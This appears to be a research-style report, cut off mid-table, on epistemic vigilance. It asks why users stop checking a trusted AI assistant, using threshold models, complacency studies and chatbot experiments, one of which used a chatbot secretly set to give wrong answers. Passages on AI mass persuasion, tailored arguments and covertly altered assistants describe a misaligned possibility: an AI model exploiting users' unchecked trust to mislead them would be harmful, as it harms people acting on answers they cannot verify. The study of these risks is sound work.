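# When epistemic vigilance fails against a trusted AI advisor

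## What epistemic vigilance is and why it usually works

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks by which people judge whether to believe what others tell them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) is the standard statement of the theory. It argues that humans depend unusually heavily on communication, which exposes them to error and deceit, and that a suite of cognitive mechanisms keeps that risk low enough for people to benefit from listening. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, now prefers the term "open vigilance" because the checks let people accept useful information as well as reject bad information. Writers on propaganda and advertising cite the theory to explain why these change fewer minds than most people suppose. Some extend the reasoning to artificial intelligence and expect people's core values to withstand it as they have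 withstood other persuaders.

The theory developed around human speakers, such as neighbours, salesmen and politicians on television. A trusted AI advisor, meaning an AI assistant that a person consults regularly and whose answers they usually accept, differs from most of these speakers in four ways. It has earned trust by being right, it may supply most of what the person hears on a subject, it can repeat the same claim over months of use, and many of its answers concern matters the person cannot verify. How these conditions affect the checks depends on how the checks ordinarily work.

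Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust strangers not to collide with them because everyone watches other people's paths a little, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody looks distracted or aggressive.

### The four checks

A listener can check a message or its source. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed the evidence on both and concluded that these checks work well: people compare messages with their background beliefs, and they adjust their trust to the source's competence and benevolence. Weighing the arguments offered is a fourth check.

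The plausibility check compares a claim with what one already believes. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Mercier gave the example of someone who reports an elephant in the backyard, which clashes with most of what people know about elephants and backyards. According to Sperber and colleagues, the check takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind, so the listener doesn't have to search their whole memory for contradictions. How the listener responds to a clash depends on the source. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses him. If a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener believes him, since the man should know his own age and the listener's guess was weak. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the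 listener has to revise either the belief or their trust in the source, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

This check is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, and it tends to make people too stubborn. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that when people estimate the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, though moving halfway would make sense if both people knew equally much.

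In the competence check, people judge whether a source is in a position to know, chiefly from its access and track record. Someone who saw a mutual friend last week knows more about her than someone who has not, and a friend who once repaired a computer becomes the person to ask about computers. In experiments that Sperber and colleagues review, three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before. Ideally a listener would decide how much to trust a source separately for each topic and occasion, but that takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression, which they form very fast. Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and their trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73 with the ratings people gave with no time limit.

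In the motive check, the listener judges whether the source has an interest in misleading them. Sperber and his co-authors give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier distinguishes short-term from long-term interests. At a poker table, nobody believes even a brother who advises them to fold, because during the game he gains when they lose. Away from the table, the same brother has good reason to be honest, since a lie would damage a relationship they both need.

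The remaining check applies to arguments. People may accept a conclusion they would not take on someone's word if they see that it follows from things they already accept. In experiments using short logical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, participants who felt sure of that answer gave it up fairly easily once they heard a good argument for the right one. Sperber and colleagues treat reasoning itself as a tool for vigilance. On their view, people are one-sided when they look for reasons to support their own position and careful when they examine someone else's. This division of labour works well when the people talking disagree, but it leads to overconfidence in a group where everybody already agrees.

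A claim that contradicts what a person believes normally fails the plausibility check unless a good argument supports it or the person trusts its source more than the belief. When people accept such a claim on trust, they rely only on their checks of the source's competence and motives.

Some psychologists doubt that the checks run all the time. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards, if at all. They asked participants to learn supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each sentence with the signal TRUE or FALSE. When they distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that knowing such a sentence was false was of no use to the participants, so they had no reason to spend effort on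 it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. The exchange supports the modest claim that people check statements when the answer matters to them and accept many others unchecked.

Mercier uses the same point to explain why so many people profess strange things. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which come mostly from perception or simple testimony and guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold with equal confidence but seldom act on. This report uses "reflective belief" to mean one that a person holds because a trusted source endorses it, often without fully understanding it. An employee who has watched the boss shred documents is frightened and keeps quiet, whereas someone who believes on the word of others that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September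 says so in public and expects no reprisal. Mercier grants that false reflective beliefs can seriously harm a society, but he claims that they do little harm to the individual who holds them, and that people are less vigilant when they have little at stake.

### The evolutionary argument and Michaelian's objection

One argument that the checks work is evolutionary and goes back to Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's work on animal signals in the 1970s and 1980s. For communication to last, both sides have to gain from it on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and listeners who were regularly harmed by messages would evolve to stop listening. Some animals keep communication reliable by using signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that jumps on the spot in front of wild dogs shows them that it is fit enough to outrun them, because a sick gazelle cannot do it. Human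 speech has no such guarantee, since lying takes no more physical effort than telling the truth and speakers often stand to gain from it. Because people have kept listening to each other anyway, they must have some way of sorting good messages from bad.

Mercier thinks suspicion probably came first, and he rejects the view that gullible ancestors slowly learned it in an arms race. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points to help them find something, whereas people rely on communication for nearly everything they do. On his account, people could become this open because they were able to check what they were told. If he is right, we should expect people who cannot apply these checks to stop updating their beliefs rather than accept whatever they hear. He cites the Korean War, in which captors starved and beat prisoners of war and made them study communist texts, but won almost no genuine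 converts.

These mechanisms evolved for life in small groups, and the world is very different now. Mercier accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that people do sometimes believe bad information, but they more often make the mistake of rejecting good information. People who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen, he said, have all heard the correct version somewhere.

The philosopher Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), agrees that human communication is mostly reliable but denies that listeners make it so. His main evidence is research on lie detection. Across many experiments, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also look for the wrong signs. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that measured gaze, five found that liars avert their eyes more than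 truth-tellers do, six found the reverse, and 35 found no relationship.

Even the four points above chance may owe little to skill. Michaelian borrows an analogy from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, in which every student scores about 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions. Each student may have learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest, or ten questions may have been so easy that everyone got them right and the other ninety so hard that everyone had to guess. Levine argues that lie detection looks like the second case, because people differ much less in how well they catch lies than in how transparently they tell them. The experiments with children also leave open how much skill is involved, because in most of them the experimenters told the children which puppet was mean or unreliable, or let them watch it make mistakes, before testing whom they would believe.

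On this view, what people say is reliable because speakers are mostly honest. Lying takes mental effort, because the liar has to suppress the true answer and keep an invented one coherent. It also troubles people who have absorbed the norms against it, and it damages the liar's reputation if discovered. Drawing on work about animal signals, Michaelian says the threat to reputation works only if others can verify claims fairly easily and speakers caught lying are penalized. People seldom spot a lie as they hear it, but physical evidence or a third party often exposes it later.

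Michaelian's objection concerns only on-the-spot judgements of honesty. He leaves open how well people judge competence, and he counts finding out afterwards as ordinary sensitivity to evidence rather than vigilance. Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that nobody is good at reading lies from behaviour, and had emphasised how people adjust their trust to the topic and the situation. Still, Michaelian attributes part of the listener's protection to what deters human liars, such as effort and guilt. This matters for machines because there is no ground for assuming that effort or guilt restrains a language model, and a company that sells one suffers for a false answer only if somebody discovers it. Michaelian suggests that a strong readiness to believe may have suited small groups, where lies tended to come out, and may suit large societies less well.

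### Limited media effects and the inference to values

The theory's other main support is the record of mass persuasion. Campaigns, advertising and propaganda usually change few people's opinions, a pattern researchers call limited media effects. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) relies heavily on this record. According to a description of the book on a Social Science Research Council site, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion "fail miserably".

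In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled field experiments in which campaigns contacted some American voters and left comparable voters alone. They found that in general elections the contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Firms keep paying for advertising, though, which suggests that it does sway shoppers. Mercier's explanation, discussed in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, is that brands of soda or toothpaste are often nearly identical, so a shopper loses nothing by following a small nudge while the firm gains a great deal. The reviewer accepts this and adds that the same responsiveness leaves an opening for manipulation.

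People infer from limited media effects that a person's core values should resist influence, whether it comes from a party, an advertiser or an AI system. Professional persuaders with money and strong motives can barely shift a vote, and basic values are more deeply held than voting preferences. The plausibility check should also be strictest where beliefs are most entrenched.

Each step is reasonable, but the evidence covers only certain kinds of source. A campaign leaflet is a short message from a stranger with an obvious interest, and its failure shows how people treat such messages. An average effect of zero on candidate choice is also weak evidence about what years of conversation might do to someone's moral outlook. Mercier himself stressed in the 80,000 Hours interview that values do change. Over about forty years, many individuals in Western countries came to favour same-sex marriage,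 and the arrival of younger generations accounts for only part of the change. He attributes the rest to everybody discussing the issue for a long time with relatives, friends and colleagues, though he admits that the evidence for this is indirect. He also mentions an experiment in which canvassers talked with people at their doors about transgender rights and produced a small but discernible change in attitudes. The evidence therefore supports a resistant core against leaflets and commercials, but we can infer much less from it about a source that people treat more like a knowledgeable friend.

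### What persuasion takes, and Mercier's view of AI

In Mercier's account, people can be persuaded, but it takes trust that a source has built and maintained over a long time, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments. He interprets even Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments this way. Participants gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger, on the instructions of an experimenter at Yale. About a quarter of those who had no suspicion that the set-up was fake went on to the highest voltage. Commands alone tended to fail, so the experimenter had to argue that the work was scientifically important. Participants could also take the university's prestige as a sign of competence, which it normally is.

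Wiblin then asked Mercier about four ways AI might mislead the public. It might flood the internet with articles supporting one conclusion, write more persuasively than any human, tailor its arguments to each reader, or produce so much junk that people give up on finding the truth. "I don't think we should worry," Mercier told 80,000 Hours. He added that he knew about misinformation but not much about language models, and that he expected the technology to do more good than harm for public information.

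Mercier's reasons are limits that any persuader faces. Attention is the scarcest resource. The internet already holds more articles on any subject than anybody will read, and while a few thousand dollars will pay for an opinion piece, getting even a modest number of people to read it costs much more. Personal conversation does persuade, and Mercier expects that the philosopher Peter Singer would convince many more of his readers if he could answer each one individually. But Mercier could not see how anyone would hold such conversations on a large scale, given how little time people have. Reputation also matters, because he said information stays reliable as long as somebody vouches for it and others can punish that person when it proves false. He added that competition helps, since a rival would expose errors that a town's only newspaper can get away with.

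In all four of Wiblin's scenarios, somebody pushes content at a public that did not ask for it, whereas people go to a trusted AI advisor with questions. Each of the four conditions may loosen one of Mercier's limits.

People who have come to trust an AI assistant through its good answers bring it their next question unprompted and read the reply, whereas a campaign has to buy even a few seconds of attention. The assistant also has two of the things Mercier says persuasion requires, a history of trust and demonstrated expertise, so it can persuade people of claims they would otherwise reject as implausible. The number of conversations is no longer a constraint either, since a company can run as many individual exchanges as its users want.

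Information dominance, when one source supplies most of what a person hears on a subject, removes the rival sources the person could compare it with. It may also worsen another problem. When Wiblin asked Mercier where vigilance goes wrong, he said that people fail to notice when many voices share one source, and they count the agreement as independent confirmation. If a person's friends and colleagues consult the same assistant, their agreement with it adds little evidence, though it may feel like a lot.

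Repeating a claim is expensive for an advertiser, but a tool that somebody uses every day can do it at almost no cost. A statement seems truer to people who have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition could also weaken the plausibility check indirectly, because people judge new claims against what they have already absorbed.

An answer is uncheckable if the user can't find out whether it is true, before or after acting on it, with the effort they are willing to make. Such answers threaten the limit that rests on reputation. An error that nobody finds doesn't damage the advisor's reputation, so the penalty Mercier describes doesn't apply. Uncheckable answers also fail Michaelian's condition for deterrence, which is that claims be easy to verify.

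Sperber and colleagues foresaw some of this. They wrote that the mechanisms they described are not geared to filtering information that spreads through whole populations, where undeserved reputations can grow because everybody repeats them. They were nonetheless fairly unworried about Google, observing that people had adopted it because it worked and seemed to treat a high ranking as a reason to look at a page first and then examine it with ordinary care. A single finished answer gives the reader less to compare than a list of links does.

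### Two senses of failure

Vigilance can fail in two ways. A person may apply the checks badly to the available evidence, for instance by believing an answer because it is well written. Or they may apply the checks well and still accept a falsehood because nothing in that evidence indicated it was false.

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, science education researcher Kubsch (2026) defines calibrated vigilance as scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be. Kubsch splits it into two quantities from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of how observers tell signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person separates sound claims from unsound ones, which depends on what they already know. The criterion is the threshold at which they scrutinise a claim instead of trusting it. People who are too trusting accept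 errors, while people who are too vigilant redo work that the source had already done properly.

Kubsch judges calibration by the evidence the reader holds, since no reader can see a system's true reliability. Readers are calibrated when they trust a claim that their knowledge gives them no reason to doubt, and uncalibrated when they trust it because it sounded confident, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. Kubsch thinks fluent AI prose constantly encourages the second kind of trust. In what follows, calibration means how well a person's trust in a source matches the evidence they have of its reliability.

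Both kinds of failure can produce the same behaviour. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged between 5 and 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. A patient who follows one of those answers because it sounds confident has used the checks badly. Another patient, who follows the same answer after months of good advice from the same chatbot, with no medical knowledge that contradicts it and no doctor to ask, has used them about as well as anyone could. Which kind of failure it is depends on how much effort a check would have taken. Kubsch counts following up a citation or asking a teacher as part of proper scrutiny, and expects a gap in one's knowledge to prompt it. A reader who notices such a gap and could fill it in a minute therefore has less of an excuse.

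The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. A common measure is the override rate, the share of wrong AI answers that users reject, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that vigilance has failed. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user working alone would be right 70% of the time, and she can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong. If she accepts every answer, she is right 95% of the time. If she replaces a random tenth of the answers with her own, her accuracy falls to 92.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70), assuming she does as well on the questions the assistant gets wrong as on the others. Her best policy is therefore to accept every answer, which gives an override rate of zero.

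## How a record of accuracy reduces checking

The user in that example couldn't tell which answers were wrong. More often, a person can find out by opening the page the assistant cites, running the code it wrote or calling a pharmacist. She then has to decide whether checking the assistant's competence is worth the effort, and each good answer makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Even a careful person can therefore stop checking an accurate assistant.

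### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that an answer is wrong, and d the chance that a check would reveal the error. L is what she would lose by acting on a wrong answer, and c is what the check costs her, in the same units as L. If she doesn't check, she expects to lose p × L. If she does, she pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L to the errors that her check misses. The check therefore pays when

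p × d × L > c, which is the same as p > c / (d × L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the checking threshold. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error she misses loses her an hour. The threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. She should check as long as she thinks more than 4.2% of answers are wrong.

Her estimate of p comes from experience. Suppose she starts by expecting one answer in five to be wrong, but isn't very sure of it. A Beta(1,4) distribution can represent this belief, treating her as if she had already seen one wrong answer and four right ones. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, her estimate is 1 / (5 + n), which is 10% after five answers, 6.7% after ten and 4.0% after twenty, at which point she has crossed the threshold and stops checking. If she asks four questions a day, this takes one working week.

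Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence of a low error rate. An assistant that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of producing such a run, so by the usual 95% standard she can't rule out an error rate that high. If that were the true rate, each further check would save her nearly five minutes more than it took. She stops checking because her best single estimate of the error rate has fallen below her threshold, even though, on her own beliefs, she should still see a 36% chance that the true rate is above it.

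The calculation also assumes that each of her twenty checks settled whether the answer was right. If her checks miss a fifth of errors, as d = 0.8 implies, some of the answers she passed may have been wrong. She then needs 25 clean checks before she stops, and twenty clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. A more far-sighted user would keep checking for longer, because she also learns something about later answers from each check. But she learns less from each successive clean check, and over any limited period of use she stops too.

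The number of checks depends heavily on how long each one takes. If a check took twenty seconds, the threshold would be 0.7% and she would need 140 correct answers to reach it. If it took ten minutes, the threshold would be 21% and she would never check, even though she expects one answer in five to be wrong. She should check more when errors are more serious. If an error would lose her ten hours, she should keep checking until she has seen 236 correct answers. This assumes that she keeps a separate estimate for each kind of question. If she relies on a general impression, good answers about recipes may make her less careful about checking answers about medicines.

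Once she stops checking, her estimate of the error rate stays at 4%, because it changes only when she finds out whether an answer was right. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper model and the error rate rises to 20%. She now loses an average of twelve minutes per unchecked answer, compared with 4.4 minutes if she checked, but she has the same grounds for trust as the day before. The same is true if somebody deliberately alters the assistant. She will notice errors that come to light without checking, such as code that crashes or a train that does not exist, but if she buys a slightly worse insurance policy on the assistant's advice, she will probably never know.

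### Steady performance and divided attention

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automatic systems described this problem long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

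After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. The researchers called this complacency and considered their results the first empirical evidence of how it affects performance. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

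That last result fits the checking rule well. Looking at a gauge takes almost no effort if you have no other job, but it takes a busy pilot's attention away from steering. Somebody who consults an AI assistant in the middle of other work is closer to the busy pilot. The main result fits less well. Automation that regularly gets worse keeps reminding people that it can fail, which should keep their estimate of p high. But some of the constant automation was constantly poor, so the people who used it should have kept checking too. If they also relaxed, then steadiness itself dulls attention, and people's estimates of the error rate are only part of the explanation.

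Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, looked for the same tendency in office work. He hired 181 professional recruiters, gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post, and told them to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates deserved an interview. Some recruiters worked without AI. The rest received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and he told them in their instructions how accurate their tool was.

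Each recruiter first assessed four applications alone, and those assigned a tool then assessed eight more with its help. After each of these decisions, recruiters learned whether they had been correct. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the tool that was 85% accurate followed its advice more often than recruiters with the 75% tool. They also spent less time on each application and opened fewer sections of it, though the difference in time was clearer. They had only eight trial rounds to judge the tool for themselves, so most of what they knew about its record came from the instructions. A good reputation can evidently reduce users' effort before they have much experience with a tool.

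### Whether less effort means worse decisions

Dell'Acqua argued that a better tool could lead to worse decisions. In his mathematical model, a recruiter sees the AI's score for a candidate, then accepts it or pays a fixed cost to examine the candidate herself. He assumes for simplicity that an examination always reveals the truth. The recruiter examines a candidate only if the score leaves enough doubt to justify the cost. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she examines everybody, or with a perfect one, because she doesn't need to examine anybody, so mistakes occur only when the AI is between these extremes.

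Suppose that half the candidates are suitable and that an examination costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. If the AI alone would be right 75% of the time, the recruiter in the model accepts 20% of its verdicts without an examination and makes the wrong decision in 1% of all cases. If the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time, she accepts 59% of its verdicts without an examination and is wrong in 1.6% of all cases. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, her error rate falls to 0.7%.

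The recruiter is better off with the second tool than with the first, because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra mistakes. Her employer is worse off, because it wants accurate decisions and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. In this model, then, decisions can get worse even though the person making them is perfectly rational.

The experiment offers only weak support for this prediction. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with either imperfect tool were more accurate on average than recruiters with none. Those with the 75% tool did somewhat better than those with the 85% tool, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the advantage. They were more willing to go against the AI's advice, which helped them with the 75% tool but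 hurt them with the perfect one.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) worked out the recruiters' accuracy from the regression results. On his reading, they made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse tool and 74.4% with the better one. By these figures, recruiters with the better tool did slightly better than those with no AI, although a passage Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes them as deciding worse.

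Collins also points out that the better tool would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters who had it lost more than ten percentage points by overruling it, so in terms of accuracy they trusted it too little. The model is wrong here because it rests on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort finds the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. Recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

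The difference in accuracy between the two groups may not replicate. Its p-value was only just below 0.05, and the groups' instructions differed in more than the percentage, since one group read that the tool had performed "very well" and the other that it had performed "well". Collins doubts that the numbers themselves mattered and expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a repeat of the experiment. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which are the ones that bear on vigilance. A recruiter who spends less time on each application is less likely to notice if the tool later gets worse, even if relying on it serves her well today.

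### Trust that people bring with them

People often come to a new assistant with an opinion they formed elsewhere. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people's reliance on a chatbot that had done nothing to earn it during the experiment. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a wrong answer comes readily to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents.

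Participants solved seven such puzzles. Those with access to AI had a ChatGPT window in the survey and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, in random order, with a short explanation each time. It was wrong about half the time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Their override rate was 42.3%, compared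 with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The override rate covers only puzzles on which participants opened the chat and received a wrong answer. The other AI columns also include puzzles on which participants could have used the chatbot but didn't. In the first experiment, participants therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer (0.528 × 0.798).

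The researchers call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use the tool but keep thinking for themselves. Across the three experiments combined, they looked at cases in which someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, and classified 73.2% of them as surrender. In 19.7% the participant rejected the advice and got the puzzle right, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

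These labels describe a state of mind but are assigned from an outcome. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of on their own, and more than half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. Somebody who had already settled on ten cents and opened the chat to confirm it is counted as having surrendered. The plausibility check gave that person no warning, because the wrong answer already looked right. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much the chatbot changed people's answers.

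A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. That is 14 points across all puzzles. If the whole effect came from the puzzles where people opened the chat, the fall on those was roughly 27 points. The effect is still large, and people did not seem to notice it. Participants with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without, and getting more wrong answers from the chatbot did not reliably lower their confidence.

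A chatbot that is wrong half the time can't have earned this trust during seven puzzles. In the first two experiments nobody told participants how they were doing, so they had no simple way to discover its error rate. They presumably judged it by the reputation ChatGPT had from ordinary use, although the researchers had secretly altered this version. In that respect they resemble the user who stopped checking before the company changed the model. But the experiments don't show how trust builds up, since each person took part only once. Shaw and Nave list the effect of repeated use as a question for future research.

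It is harder to decide whether the participants used their checks badly. Verifying an answer took little effort, since anyone can add five cents to $1.05 and see that the sum is right. But participants in the first two experiments lost nothing by making a mistake, so L was close to zero and, under the rule, they had no reason to check. This agrees with Mercier's view that people are less vigilant when they have little at stake.

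The third experiment gives his view further support. With pay and feedback, people rejected wrong answers more often and also accepted right answers more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). They had become better at telling the two apart, which a general rise in suspicion would not explain. Since pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't show whether people improved because they had more to lose from an error or because they learned how often the chatbot was wrong.

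Yet even these participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they received. They would have missed some of these puzzles anyway, since people in the same group missed 36% of puzzles without AI. The remaining gap of 22 percentage points is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because a check takes seconds and the chatbot had already visibly failed, which gave most of them at least some reason to be more careful.

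In the second experiment, which tested 485 people, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72.3% of the time) as without one (74.6%), even though the limit left less time to check them. Perhaps most of those who opened the chat were not going to check anyway.

Seven puzzles with a well-known trap can't show that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research to managers as evidence of this. The researchers say the test captures one specific form of thinking, and they recommend studies of everyday decisions and moral judgement.

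### Errors that people see

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and they considered this avoidance an error. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion. If the aversion is strong enough, a few bad answers will undo the trust an assistant has built over months of good ones. However, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's when the task is well structured.

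The checking rule requires some loss of trust after an error. If the user who has seen twenty correct answers then sees a wrong one, her estimate of the error rate rises from 4.0% to 7.7%. This puts her back above the threshold, and she will need 23 more checks without an error before she stops checking again. Dell'Acqua proves that aversion improves decisions in his model, because people who underrate the AI examine more cases themselves. The proof assumes that examination always finds the truth, but his recruiters lost accuracy when they overruled the better tool.

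But aversion protects people only against errors they recognise. A user who no longer checks sees few of the assistant's mistakes, and so has little reason to lose trust. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, for example, participants received wrong answers to about half their puzzles and became no less confident. The group given feedback, which could see its mistakes, rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people without feedback.

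A recent experiment shows how strongly people react to a visible error, although a human made the error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) put 157 people in the position of a student planning a course schedule with an academic advisor. The participants could not verify the advice. In some versions, the advisor at first failed to notice that a course was invalid. The advisor then found the problem by checking a rule book, or an AI tool caught it, either when the advisor consulted it or while automatically monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

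Participants nevertheless had less trust in a human advisor who had made a mistake than in one who had not. They rated that advisor lower on expertise, integrity and goodwill, and were less willing to use the advisor again. Their trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. This is evidence that people penalise a human advisor even for a harmless error. The experiment doesn't show whether they would penalise an AI in the same way, because its AI was never wrong.

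Participants watched the AI correct an expert but did not trust it any more for it, which also casts some doubt on the idea that accuracy quickly earns trust. However, they saw it at work only once, and Kim and colleagues note that an AI that is always right leaves little room for trust in it to vary. The result may not apply to a user who gets good answers to her own questions every day.

The other reply in defence of vigilance is that relying on an accurate source can be the best policy, as it was for the user whose assistant was right 95% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept this. But even if relying fully on the assistant is the best policy for her next answer, it may be a poor one over the next year, because the assistant could become less accurate after she has formed her opinion of it, and she can't find that out if she has stopped checking.

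### Stated trust and actual reliance

Opinion surveys can measure whether people trust AI, but whether people check its answers also depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error would do. A user could truthfully tell a pollster that she expects one answer in five to be wrong and still accept every answer, because a ten-minute check would take more time than it saves. A doctor who thinks highly of the same assistant might verify each dose it suggests, because a wrong dose could injure a patient.

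Shaw and Nave recorded participants' behaviour on the puzzles, then asked them three questions about their trust in AI. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after opening the chat. People with more trust also opened the chat more often. In the second experiment, participants who used it at least twice averaged 4.44 on trust, compared with 3.45 for those who used it once or never.

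So stated trust does help to predict who will rely on a chatbot. The order of the questions leaves the cause uncertain, because people who had just used the chatbot throughout may have reported more trust as a result. We also can't infer from a difference between people how much checking a given level of trust produces. If most respondents to a poll said they distrusted AI, we still wouldn't know how many of them checked what it told them.

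## Answers the user cannot check

People have no practical way to check the answers to many of the questions they ask an AI assistant, so they cannot weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Someone who asks whether a supplement will protect her heart, or whether she was right to stop lending money to her brother, may never learn whether the answer was correct. She still has to decide how much to trust it, and she has little to go on except how the assistant did on other questions.

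### Checkable at once, after acting, or never

Economists distinguish goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated ordinary goods, search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, illustrates these with petrol, whose qualities everybody knows; clothes, which buyers inspect in the shop; and wine, which they can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Standard examples are car repairs and medical treatment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers still worry after paying the bill that nobody did the work or that they never needed it.

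A good result doesn't show that the expert's advice was right. If a mechanic replaces sound brake shoes, the economist Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels as well as one who needed the operation. Bad results can also mislead. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt later, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

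Answers from an AI assistant divide in a similar way. The user can check some immediately, such as a sum or a quotation from a document she has open. She can check others by acting on them, for example by cooking the recipe or restarting the printer. She cannot check the rest even after acting on them. If she takes a supplement to prevent a heart attack and does not have one, she cannot tell whether it helped, because she probably would not have had one anyway.

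Some people can check an answer that others cannot. A pharmacist may know at a glance that a dose is wrong when her customer has no idea. Money also matters, since a tenant willing to pay a lawyer can find out whether the assistant has read her lease correctly.

### How trust passes to uncheckable answers

Suppose a user gets 300 answers from an assistant over a few months. She checks the 240 she can and finds that 1% are wrong. Of the 60 she can't check, 20% are wrong.

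| | Answers | Share wrong | Wrong answers | Wrong answers she finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 240 | 1% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
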